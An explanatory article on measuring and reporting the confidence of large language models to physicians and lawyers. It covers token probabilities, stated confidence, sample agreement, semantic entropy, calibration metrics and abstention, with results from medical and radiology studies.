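# Reporting AI Confidence to Clinicians, Lawyers and Other Regulated Professionals

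## What it means to report a model's confidence

A confidence report is a number or grade attached to an AI system's answer to show how likely the answer is to be right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose, so readers can learn little about accuracy from the tone. Researchers have tried several ways to get a usable number from these models. A common one is to run the model many times on the same question and use the share of runs that give the same answer as the confidence.

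Suppose an AI reads a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and tells an emergency physician that it shows no blocked coronary artery, or a legal research tool tells a lawyer that a client's claim is out of time. Each professional has a single answer to act on and remains responsible for the decision. The physician needs to know how likely it is that this patient has a blocked artery despite the reading, and whether that chance is small enough not to call the catheterisation team. The lawyer has a professional duty to check the answer anyway, but needs to know how likely it is to be wrong to decide where to check most carefully.

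Both can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice, as when the physician sends home a patient with a heart attack. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice, as when the lawyer files the claim and loses because the deadline has passed.

### Where the number comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question produces much the same text each time. If it instead samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, one early draw can change the rest of the text. With sampling, a model that reasons in writing before answering will therefore produce a different chain of reasoning on each run, and sometimes a different answer.

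*Token probability*, the most direct confidence signal, comes from this process. On a multiple-choice question, the model might give the letter C a probability of 0.97, and that figure is the score. It takes little computation to obtain, but it depends on the preceding text as well as the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured their token probabilities after different text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

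*Stated confidence* is a probability or verbal grade that the model writes when the user asks how sure it is. Users need only a chat window to get one, but it is generated text like the model's other output, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model has been right before.

Computing the *agreement score* requires running the model repeatedly on the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoning chains per question, ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer, a procedure they called self-consistency. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B model chose the most probable token at every step, it left out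 the second stop and answered 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles by different arithmetic. On a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common answer raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote also gives an agreement score, which is the share of samples that gave the winning answer. If 17 of 20 chains agree, the score is 0.85. Wang and colleagues found that this score tracked accuracy closely on the mathematics problems, and proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They reasoned that correct chains reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. This reasoning fails when errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. A model that has learned a false rule may apply it in all 20 samples, giving a wrong answer an agreement score of 1.0. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence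 Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that agreement measures how strongly the model favours its answer, not the probability that the answer is correct.

The remaining signal is *a separate model's check*. A second model receives the question and the proposed answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes two related methods, asking the original model to judge its own answer and training a small classifier on that model's internal activity. The second model can be wrong too, and checking it requires outside information. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that an evaluator that sees only questions and answers, with no known right answers for comparison, cannot in the worst case measure another model's calibration, however capable the evaluator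 is.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between reported confidence and observed accuracy. The usual illustration, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), is that 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

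Nobody can test calibration on a single answer, which is simply right or wrong. Testers need a set of questions with known answers. They sort the system's answers into groups by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

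Suppose a system has answered 100 questions and its agreement scores fall into two groups.

| Group | Answers | Mean agreement | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 60 | 0.95 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Low agreement | 40 | 0.60 | 20 (50%) | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Both gaps are overestimates, so mean agreement (0.81) is 13 percentage points higher than overall accuracy (68 of the 100 answers are right).

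The order of the groups is nevertheless correct, since answers with high agreement are right more often. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If every answer is given its group's mean score, the AUROC in this example is 0.67.

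If we replace 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.50, the order does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.67, but ECE falls to zero. Recalibration means fitting such a map from raw scores to probabilities, using cases whose right answers are known. It corrects the probabilities without changing the ranking. A system that gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.90 would rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would still report a 90% chance of being right for every wrong answer. Conversely, a system that gave all 100 answers 0.68 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its figure would be accurate on average but would not help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

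The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Confident errors raise it the most. A wrong answer at 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum, while one at 0.60 adds 0.36. Someone who always reports 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The agreement scores in the example have a Brier score of 0.21, which recalibration lowers to 0.20.

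These measures can rank models differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a comparison on four blistering diseases of the mouth, found a better Brier score for Claude (0.047 against 0.056) but a much better ECE for Gemini (0.083 against 0.251). A supplier who quotes only one measure may have chosen the one that makes its model look better.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models, mostly from 2025, 2,000 medical examination questions each and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest ECE, 0.060. ECE does not support their claim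 that a value of 0.10 means a confidently wrong recommendation in at least one decision in ten. It measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so an underconfident model can have the same value. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it reports at 80% confidence.

### How well the signals rank answers

The choice of confidence signal matters for physicians and lawyers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) put 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination to nine models in 2024. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, whether their answers were right or wrong. In every model, token probability was better than stated confidence at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For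 GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the AUROC was 0.87 for token probability and 0.70 for stated confidence. But Claude and Gemini did not give users token probabilities at the time, so the study had to leave them out.

Stated confidence and agreement need no such access. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared them on three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. On health questions, over eight runs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and agreement 0.72. On law questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, not far above chance, and agreement 0.67. Averaging the two signals gave 0.78 in health but only 0.68 in law. These were multiple-choice examination questions, which are very different from a research memo, and larger models may do better. Still, a confidence figure that is tolerably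 reliable for a physician may be unreliable for a lawyer, even when it comes from the same model and method.

### Withholding the doubtful answers

A system can use a confidence score to decide when to abstain, which means withholding an answer or sending the case to a person when the score is below a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers risk, but it also lowers coverage.

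In the worked example, a system that answers everything has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 32%. With a threshold of 0.80 on the agreement score, it answers only the high-agreement group, so coverage falls to 60% and risk to 20%. It withholds 40 answers, of which 20 were right. The order in which answers are withheld depends only on how the scores rank them, but a threshold can be read as a probability of being right only if the scores are calibrated. If a hospital wants only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right and applies that rule to the raw scores, it will let through 60 answers, 12 of them wrong. After recalibration, the same rule lets through none.

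Quoting risk without coverage is therefore close to meaningless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. One answers 5 of every 100 questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80 and gets 90% right. Wrong answers make up 0.05% of all questions for the first model and 8% for the second, but the first isn't necessarily safer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for a model that checks its own answers. At 80% coverage on school science questions, one small model's error was 36.9% when answers were ranked by average token probability and 27.1% with the self-check. On questions built around common misconceptions,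 the self-check reduced error less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and using the answer's total token probability gave a lower error of 37.5%.

When a model withholds an answer, the case also needs a next step. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates two options that a plain "abstain" combines, asking for more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician. Handing over the case also carries risk. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no model.

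### Which probability is on the screen

A display that reads "90%" can mean at least three things, and users confuse them.

A reported confidence may be the system's average accuracy, which in the worked example is 68% for every answer. This figure helps a hospital or firm decide whether to buy the system, but it is a poor guide to a single case because it averages over easy and hard questions. Calibration is also an average, and it can vary by subject. Boie and colleagues found mean expected calibration errors from 0.041 to 0.141 across medical specialties, with the worst in social and preventive medicine.

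A model's reported confidence may mean the chance that this answer is right. In the example, that chance is 80% for an answer with high agreement and 50% for one with low agreement. Strictly, each figure is the success rate of past answers with similar scores, so it applies to a new case only if that case resembles the past ones.

The reported number may instead be the chance that this patient has the disease, which is what the physician most wants to know. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is easy to work out from the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 93%, the chance of a blocked artery is 93% when the answer is "blocked artery" and 7% when it is "no blocked artery". Many other answers can't be converted this way. Suppose all 20 samples recommend a scan because the chance of a blood clot is 15%. The agreement score is 1.0 and the recommendation may well be right, but the patient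 probably has no clot. Lawyers can be misled in the same way, since a 90% chance that the claim is out of time is not a 90% chance of losing the case, which may also depend on other points.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether a model's confidence could be used as the probability of disease. They gave the records of 660 hospital patients to two older open models and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The token probabilities for "yes" were all between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. Neither token probability nor stated confidence ranked the patients better than chance on average, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions.

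Newer models can fail at the simpler task too. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) showed Gemini 3 Pro 36 ECGs five times each and asked whether an artery was blocked and how confident it was. Its mean stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so the figure would have told a physician almost nothing about whether to believe a reading. The majority answer across the five readings was correct for 55.6% of the ECGs, and the model's Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always reporting 50%. The sample is small, and two-thirds of the patients had a blocked artery, a proportion that few emergency departments see.

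## Sample agreement as a confidence score on medical questions

An early test of sample agreement in medicine used Flan-PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, ran it 41 times on each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When they withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the lowest agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with 67.6% on the whole set.

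If the 41-sample run was also about 67.6% accurate overall, about half of the withheld answers were right, and more than one in six of the remaining answers were still wrong. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. The figures are now out of date, since the best models of 2025 get about 90% of similar questions right without withholding any, but later researchers have continued to use the procedure.

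Counting agreement was easy in this test because every answer was a single letter. A physician who asks for a diagnosis gets a sentence, and different sentences can name the same disease.

### Counting agreement in free text

Suppose a model answers that question ten times for a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. Four answers are "pulmonary embolism", three are "a blood clot in the lungs", two are "pneumonia" and one is "heart attack". A program that compares the words counts four different answers and calculates an agreement score of 0.4. A physician would treat the first two wordings as the same diagnosis and get 0.7.

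In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated this merging. The model answers the question several times (ten in most of their experiments). A language model then groups the answers by meaning, and a formula turns the group sizes into a single number, the semantic entropy, which is low when most answers mean the same thing.

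Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A blood clot in the lungs" entails "a blood clot", but not the reverse, because the clot could be in a leg. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and a pair of answers, and asked whether one answer entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

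If p is a group's share of the samples, the entropy is:

entropy = − sum over groups of p × ln p

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. When the program merges the two wordings for pulmonary embolism, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 0.80 nats. The table compares this total with those for other ways ten answers could divide.

| Ten answers | Group sizes | Agreement score | Entropy (nats) |
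|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The example, wordings merged | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| The example, wordings split | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| One rival diagnosis | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Three rival diagnoses | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| All different | ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

If the program fails to merge the wordings, entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, even though the diagnoses are the same. The agreement score depends only on the size of the largest group, while entropy also reflects how the other answers divide. But "seven runs out of ten" is much easier to explain to a physician than 0.80 nats. Neither figure is a probability of being right until someone calibrates it on cases with known answers.

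This calculation is the "discrete" version of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. The main version weights each group by the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not return. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, from trivia to the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping the answers. The comparison used open models from 2023.

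The grouping can be wrong. A model asked when a television service was launched answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put the two forms in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. Medical answers have the same problem, because "pneumococcal pneumonia" entails "pneumonia" but not the reverse. The distinction may not matter to a physician deciding whether to admit the patient but may matter to one choosing an antibiotic, so no single grouping rule suits every use.

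Longer texts must first be split into separate claims, since two discharge summaries could agree on the diagnosis and differ on the dose. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. A reader could use such scores to find the doubtful sentence in a discharge summary, but scoring a whole document takes many runs.

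### Diagnosis and treatment

In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to patient cases in 2024. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ran each model 15 times per case. The 723 cases came from examination questions without their answer options, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set the researchers wrote. Physicians graded the answers. The journal cases were hard, and GPT-4 got only 32% of them right.

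The researchers measured agreement in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 identified the most common of the 15 answers and counted how many matched it. In the second, a smaller model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the embeddings were. The embedding method was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 against 0.66 to 0.74 for counting. But nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, which would have badly misled a physician who read them as probabilities. The counts were much closer to the observed accuracy. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend counting unless the user has reference cases for recalibration.

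The best agreement measure for each model had the following AUROCs.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

In three of the four models, agreement predicted correct answers less well on treatment questions than on diagnosis questions. Savage and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain less about choosing treatments. They also point out that a patient often has several acceptable treatments, but the answer key accepts only the best one.

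### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the model answers differently on different runs. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) found that how often this happens depends on the task. They tested seven open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They sampled ten answers per question, used the entropy of the answers as the score, and measured how much accuracy rose when the models abstained on the least confident half of the questions.

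| Task | AUROC | Gain from abstaining on half |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| Where patients go after the emergency department (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

On the patient records, agreement averaged 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, but on the emergency department task the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. An emergency physician who saw eight of ten runs agree would know almost nothing about whether the answer was right. One likely reason is that the decision to admit a patient depends partly on things the record leaves out, such as whether a bed is free. The model then makes the same reasonable guess from the same incomplete facts on every run.

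The same study suggests that repeated samples are more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing an answer by majority vote. Taking the majority answer of the ten changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, whereas voting had raised Flan-PaLM's score on MedQA by more than seven points. Eryılmaz and colleagues also tried 12 ways of prompting the models, most of which asked for more careful reasoning or checks. In 176 comparisons with a plain prompt, these prompts did significantly better 52 times and significantly worse 54 times. The researchers recommend using disagreement to select cases for review, and never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

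Some questions are designed to make repeated errors more likely. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, which can cause bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a brain haemorrhage was possible. Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Over 15 runs, even the best models' answers matched across runs more often than they were right, and smaller models were more overconfident.

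Part of that overconfidence may come from the test settings. Kim and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. To get some variation, they changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. Savage and colleagues had left temperature zero out of their agreement tests because the answers varied too little. DeepSeek-R1 was labelled "confidently incorrect" on 8 of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, but the label means only that at most 4 of its 15 answers were right. The wrong answers could have disagreed with one another, in which case the user would have had a low agreement score as a warning.

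### Differences between specialties

Agreement also works better in some specialties than in others. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. They sampled ten answers to each question, shuffling the answer options each time, and calculated the entropy of the choices. Overall, this gave a better combination of ranking and calibration than token probability or stated confidence.

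Testoni and Calixto tested GPT-4.1 separately, and its AUROC varied widely by specialty. It was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in neurology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science. In speech-language pathology it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model got only 31% of the questions right. Some of these figures depend on very few errors. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the 106 clinical psychology questions correctly, so the AUROC of 0.95 depends on about six wrong answers. The calibration figures are harder to believe. For speech-language pathology, Testoni and Calixto report an average of 0.016 for ECE and the Brier score, which looks far too low when most answers are wrong and the confidence score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

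A model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well agreement identified its correct answers. In a run at temperature 1, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 42% of the questions correctly, and its agreement scores had an AUROC of 0.87. Llama-3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many parameters, answered 78% correctly and had the same AUROC. A small model that lacks the relevant knowledge may guess differently each time, which makes its errors easy to spot. It would still not be a good adviser, because it would have to withhold most of its answers.

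In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of the questions right, against 85% for Llama-3.1-70B, but its agreement scores matched its observed accuracy less closely than Llama's did. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the types of question that the models got wrong more often, such as those about surgical and other procedures. A hospital that wants to use agreement in one department therefore needs test results from that department's own questions.

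### When several answers are right

Many clinical questions have several right answers, so disagreement between samples is not always a sign of error. A differential diagnosis, for example, is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Suppose the physician in the earlier example asks for one condition to rule out. Pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart attack may all be good answers, so all ten samples could be right even though the agreement score is still 0.7.

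*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headache drugs. In both, 18 of 20 sampled answers are right. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 right answers are "acetaminophen" (paracetamol), which gives an agreement score of 0.9. The second asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Twelve answers are "ibuprofen" and six are "acetaminophen", so the most common answer has an agreement score of 0.6. If the system shows the user "acetaminophen", its agreement score is only 0.3.

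MACE, a dataset built to measure the effect, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover subjects such as awards, rivers and political offices, not medicine, but the mechanism is the same. Llama-3.1-70B gave these averages.

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
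| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

On questions with one correct answer, average agreement was within about three percentage points of accuracy. Questions with six correct answers were easier, but agreement on them was lower and understated accuracy by 26 points. Between one and six correct answers, agreement fell more in larger models, by 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter model compared with 6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, since a model that has learned more of the correct answers has more to alternate between.

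If a model alternates between two acceptable antibiotics, agreement falls even though neither choice is a mistake. This could explain part of the gap between diagnosis and treatment that Savage and colleagues found. It could also lead to under-reliance, because a physician who sees a low score on a sound recommendation may reject it.

As a remedy, Wang, Ni and colleagues add up the model's token probabilities for all the sampled answers, so several well-supported answers all raise the total. This had an AUROC of 0.767 on the full mix of questions, against 0.753 for ordinary agreement. The gain is small and requires token probabilities. Without them, a program can add up the shares of samples instead, but that total is always 100%, so the AUROC is 0.50. Ignoring answers that appear in less than a quarter of the samples raises the AUROC to 0.73, still below ordinary agreement.

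Adding up confidence would also be dangerous for a question about what a patient has. Pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart attack are competing diagnoses here, and a combined score of 1.0 would hide the doubt that the physician needs to see. Someone therefore has to decide, for each type of question, whether more than one answer can be right.

### Agreement against stated confidence

Sample agreement has usually been better calibrated than stated confidence. Savage and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high in nearly every test, and on MACE it stayed above 92% while accuracy was between 48% and 62%. Stated confidence can also fail completely to rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a model that reads both images and text classified microscope images of bowel tissue.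 Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.4975, no better than chance.

Agreement doesn't always separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In the tests by Savage and colleagues, stated confidence separated them better in GPT-4 and Llama 3 than in the models before them. For diagnosis with Llama 3, it beat every measure of agreement.

In the most detailed comparison, *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 confidence methods on Llama-3.1. Thirteen used agreement between samples, ten used token probabilities and four asked the model to judge its own answer. On GPT-4.1 they could test only the 11 methods that need just the model's text, of which eight used agreement and three used self-judgement. The models had to name a diagnosis after seeing between 1% and 100% of the information about a patient. The cases came from DDXPlus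 (synthetic patients), MediTOD (doctor–patient conversations) and MedQA without its answer options. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind.

| Model and cases | Best agreement method | Best self-judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.593 | 0.628 |
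| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.667 | 0.642 |

In every row, the best self-judgement method was a form of stated confidence. It scored higher than agreement on the consultations but lower on the examination cases. The differences are small, with about 200 cases in each set, and none of the scores is high. The comparison also slightly favours agreement because, for both models, the best agreement score comes from a larger set of methods than the best self-judgement score.

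The gap was much wider on another test, which measured whether average confidence rises with accuracy as the model learns more about the patients. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy over the six levels of information was at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. The correlation between accuracy and the share of samples that gave the most common answer was 0.83 on MedQA, 0.36 on MediTOD and 0.11 on DDXPlus. Each correlation is based on only six points, but a score that barely follows accuracy is a poor guide to whether a consultation has gathered enough information.

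Ren and colleagues explain this with a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so confidence should be low. But flu is common in training text, so the model may answer "flu" in nearly every sample. The samples then agree on the most likely diagnosis without showing how likely it is. A model that has to state its confidence can at least take the missing information into account.

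The difference affected diagnoses in a simulation. Ren and colleagues built an AI agent that kept questioning a virtual patient until its confidence passed a threshold. When the agent used agreement to measure confidence, the average consultation lasted 18 utterances and 30% of the diagnoses were right, compared with 25 utterances and 36% when it used stated confidence. Part of the gap between these results may come from the thresholds, since a stricter one would have made the agreement-based agent keep asking for longer.

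Stated confidence was also less stable. When the researchers repeated one or two exchanges from a consultation in different words, without adding information, the stated figure for a case varied by 48% of its average, compared with 24% for agreement. Their method, MedConf, is meant to make self-judgement steadier by tying it to evidence. It looks up the expected symptoms of the proposed disease, checks which of them the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned, and prompts the model for a confidence score based on that list. MedConf had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80 and outperformed the other methods in all six rows, although it too needs several steps for each answer.

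### Getting by with fewer runs

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed, and Savage and colleagues consider it a poor choice for urgent or very frequent tasks. Very small samples give a coarse score. With two runs, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1.0, so most answers have tied scores.

Del and colleagues also tested samples of fewer than eight runs. On health questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.63 with two runs and 0.70 with five, while stated confidence reached 0.70 with a single run. Averaging the two signals gave an AUROC of 0.76 after two runs, better than either signal alone after eight. On law questions, the average had an AUROC of 0.65 after two runs, slightly worse than agreement alone after eight.

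A single run may be enough to estimate confidence for models that write out their reasoning. Testoni and Calixto measured the length of the reasoning and counted the self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it. They fitted a simple formula to these three counts on 40% of their medical questions and tested it on the rest. In two reasoning models, the score performed close to semantic entropy over ten samples. In the less common specialties, it still worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but was much less helpful for the other model, s1.1-32B. Unlike raw agreement, the score must first be fitted on questions with known answers.

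## Turning twenty answers per radiology case into a probability

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on radiology cases with known answers. Four models answered each case 20 times. The scores were mostly too high, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before displaying them.

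### The cases and the scores

The cases came from the teaching website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Of 330 quizzes posted since 2000, the researchers kept the 94 with multiple-choice answers. Every case included ultrasound images, and some also included CT or MRI. The models also received the patient's age and sex and a line about the complaint or medical history, then chose one of five answers. On the median case, 59% of the website's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had chosen the correct answer.

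GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1, and stated a confidence from 0% to 100% each time. Han and colleagues calculated three scores from the repeated answers. The *majority share* is the agreement score under another name. *Relative entropy* puts the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With p again standing for each option's share of the answers, the formula is:

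relative entropy = 1 − H ÷ log₂ 5, where H = − sum over options of p × log₂ p

The result is 1 when all 20 answers agree and 0 when they spread evenly over the five options. To get the *Top Weighted Score*, the program multiplies each option's share of the answers by the average stated confidence of those answers, then takes the highest product.

Suppose a model chooses option A 12 times with an average stated confidence of 80%, and option B 8 times with 90%. The majority share is 0.60 and the relative entropy is 0.58. The weighted scores are 0.48 for A and 0.36 for B, so the Top Weighted Score is 0.48.

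### Results for the four models

By majority vote over 20 answers, Gemini got 72% of the cases right, GPT-5 68%, Claude 55% and GPT-4o 47%. The first table gives the AUROC of each score and, for comparison, that of the confidence stated in the model's first answer.

| Model | Majority share | Relative entropy | Top Weighted Score | First stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 | 0.532 |
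| GPT-5 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 | 0.719 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 | 0.597 |

The second gives the ECE.

| Model | Majority share | Relative entropy | Top Weighted Score | First stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.176 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.192 | 0.340 |
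| GPT-4o | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.356 | 0.468 |

GPT-4o's majority share, the fraction of its twenty answers that matched the most common one, would have badly misled a radiologist. The model was right 47% of the time, but its average majority share was about 88%, assuming the calibration errors behind its ECE of 0.413 were all overconfident. Its best Brier score was 0.368 and Claude's was 0.259, so both would have done better by reporting 50% for every case, which scores 0.25.

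Han and colleagues favour the Top Weighted Score, the only score that separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all four models. The evidence for it is weaker than the tables suggest, because they devised the score after seeing these 94 cases and tested it on the same ones. The differences between scores are also small for a sample of this size. For Gemini, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.73 to 0.92 for the Top Weighted Score and from 0.68 to 0.90 for the majority share. For Claude, the first stated confidence ranked answers better than any of the three scores.

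Part of the improvement in ECE is arithmetic. A model's stated confidence is rarely 100%, so multiplying by it lowers the score, which usually brings an overconfident score closer to the actual accuracy. Relative entropy has a similar effect near the top of the scale, where 18 matching answers out of 20 give 0.80 rather than 0.90 if the other two agree with each other. Recalibration can correct overconfidence directly, whichever formula produced the score.

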